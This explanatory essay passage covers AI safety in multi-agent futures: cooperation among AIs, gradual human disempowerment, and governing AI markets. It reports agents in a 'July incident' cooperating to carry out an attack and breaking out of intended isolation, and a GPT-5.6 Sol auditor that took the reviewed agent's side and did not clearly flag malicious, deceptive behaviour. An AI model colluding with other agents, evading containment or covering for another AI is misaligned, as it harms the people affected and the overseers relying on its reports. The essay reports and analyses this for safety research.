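One hope is that the members of a lasting society would be decent because they have to be able to rely on one another. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued for this in a December 2025 talk that contrasted two futures. In one, a single AI improves itself until it dominates the world, and almost everything depends on whether its values are good. In the other, perhaps trillions of AIs compete, and many people fear that this competition would eliminate every value that doesn't help an AI gain resources.

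Millidge doubts this because competition in nature has produced both diversity and cooperation. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet many species coexist, partly because each successful species creates openings for others. Human friendship, kindness and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperated did better than individuals who did not. He thinks a society of AIs might develop similar values for the same reason.

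He is careful about the conditions, which include roughly equal power, gains from trade and a memory of who has behaved badly. A standard model from game theory shows why they matter. Suppose two traders earn R each time they deal honestly, one can earn T by cheating an honest partner, and each earns P per round once trust has broken down. If they will meet again with probability w after each deal, honesty pays when

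$$w\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Suppose each side earns £3 if both are honest (R), £1 if both cheat (P), and £5 if it cheats an honest partner (T). Honesty then pays if the chance of meeting again is at least 50%. Two AIs that need each other's services could easily be in this position.

Now suppose one trader is an AI and the other a person, and the AI has enough other partners to earn £2.90 a round without the person. The required chance rises to 95%. If the AI would earn £3 or more without the person, it has no selfish reason to stay honest, however often they meet. So AIs could have good reasons to trust one another but no selfish reason to treat people well. Millidge himself lists large gaps in power among the things that could prevent cooperative values from developing.

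He adds that AIs might be able to read one another's internal workings, or merge instead of trading. They would then hardly need trust, and some of the values humans developed to deal with cheats might disappear. An AI could still care about people for their own sake, but its developers would have to give it that value, because the need to cooperate with other AIs would not guarantee it.

In one small case during the July incident, the group did restrain a member. An agent found that it could email the owner of a private data set, and asked on the message board whether it should. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely made much difference. The trust among these agents mostly helped them carry out the attack.

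### Whether people would keep their place

The 2012 commenter hoped that people would survive as nodes in the network. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how they could lose their influence even if no AI attacked them. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. Companies serve customers because customers have wages to spend. If AIs took over most of the work, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. People could keep voting and shopping while their choices mattered less and less.

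A society of AIs could do most of its trade internally. If an AI can write a report using 10p of electricity and hardware, a person who needs an hour to write an equally good one can't charge more than 10p for it. Economic theory suggests that people can usually find something to sell even to those who are better at everything, but their wage may be too low to live on. People who owned the hardware or received a share of its earnings would be much better off.

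Keeping people involved only in name may not help much either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where AI helps to read scans. Senior radiologists practise less and their skills fade, while junior ones learn from the AI's notes. The doctors tend to confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations. A doctor still approves every scan, but fewer and fewer of them can notice a mistake.

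Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI continues to progress without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out. If progress stopped while AIs still needed people for a large part of the work, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Governments could also decide to protect human influence, though Kulveit and colleagues think this would take a great deal of research, regulation and international coordination.

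This scenario is the most serious problem for the reassuring argument because the two share so many assumptions. The AIs are numerous, the change is slow and visible, and there is no single hostile goal, yet humanity still loses control of its future. So even if the civilisation claim is right about how AI will develop, it doesn't follow that the result will be safe.

### Aligning one model or governing many

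People who expect one dominant AI concentrate on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. If a single model, alone or in many copies, will make most of the important decisions, its values matter most. Those who expect a society of AIs put more weight on rules and institutions.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think general intelligence might first appear as "patchwork AGI", a group of AIs that have complementary skills but aren't generally intelligent individually. A developer could test every member of such a group and still miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should deal with one another in controlled markets, with records that auditors can check, reputations that agents can lose and people who oversee the whole system.

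These markets could be closed off from the human economy or partly connected to it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for high-risk industries may have to prove themselves in a closed market first. If nobody plans anything, the result will probably be a fully open market, where AI agents join the existing economy. A closed market would be safer for experiments, but the July incident shows that isolation can fail even when a developer intends it. A market also has to be at least partly open for people to get anything useful from it.

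Trivedi and colleagues explain why aligning each AI would not be enough. Most developers train and test an AI as though the rest of the world will not react to it. In the usual mathematical description, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a turns situation s into situation s′ is fixed. Once the AI is in use, people, companies and other AIs adapt to its way of choosing actions, or policy, π. The probabilities then depend on that policy:

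$$P_{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)\ne P(s'\mid s,a)$$

One of their examples is a city in which AIs book restaurant tables. Suppose three booking systems have 30 customers each and compete for 60 tables, which go to requests at random. If every system makes one request per customer, 67% of customers get a table. If one system starts making two requests per customer, about 75% of its customers get a table and only 50% of everyone else's do, so the other systems have an incentive to copy it. When all three make two requests per customer, only 56% of customers get a table, and about ten tables stand empty because some customers hold two. If one system alone then went back to single requests, only 40% of its customers would get a table.

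Each system does exactly what its customers want, so better alignment with those customers would not solve the problem, but a deposit on every booking might. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on a good arrangement instead of a bad one. They want developers to test AIs against other AIs that adapt, design institutions alongside the AIs, and ensure that people keep real choices. They also warn that AIs can change within days, while laws and habits take months or years. In the July incident, agents invented mailboxes, vetoes and signatures in less than a week.

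The two kinds of remedy deal with different dangers:

| Source of the danger | Aligning each model | Rules and institutions for many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a harmful goal, in one copy or many | Removes the cause, if it works | Help only if someone independent can stop the model |
| Well-behaved AIs whose choices add up to harm | Leaves most of the problem | Can remove the cause |
| AIs that trade with one another and no longer need people | Helps if the AIs want people to keep their influence | Help if people keep the power to set and enforce the rules |

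Even one very powerful AI would probably have to deal with other AIs, companies and governments. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that such an AI would therefore need more than the controls designed for weaker agents, and warns that checking each agent is not enough to make the whole system safe.

Institutions need members that are at least partly aligned or independent of one another. Markets and courts restrain people because a cheat usually cannot find enough accomplices or a friendly judge. If the auditors and most of the traders were copies of one model, they might overlook the same things or side with one another. METR faced a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an incident that involved other instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear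 that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that this was deliberate, but it could not rule out that the model had misled it elsewhere. A model from another company might be a more independent auditor, although leading models from different companies also share many of their errors.
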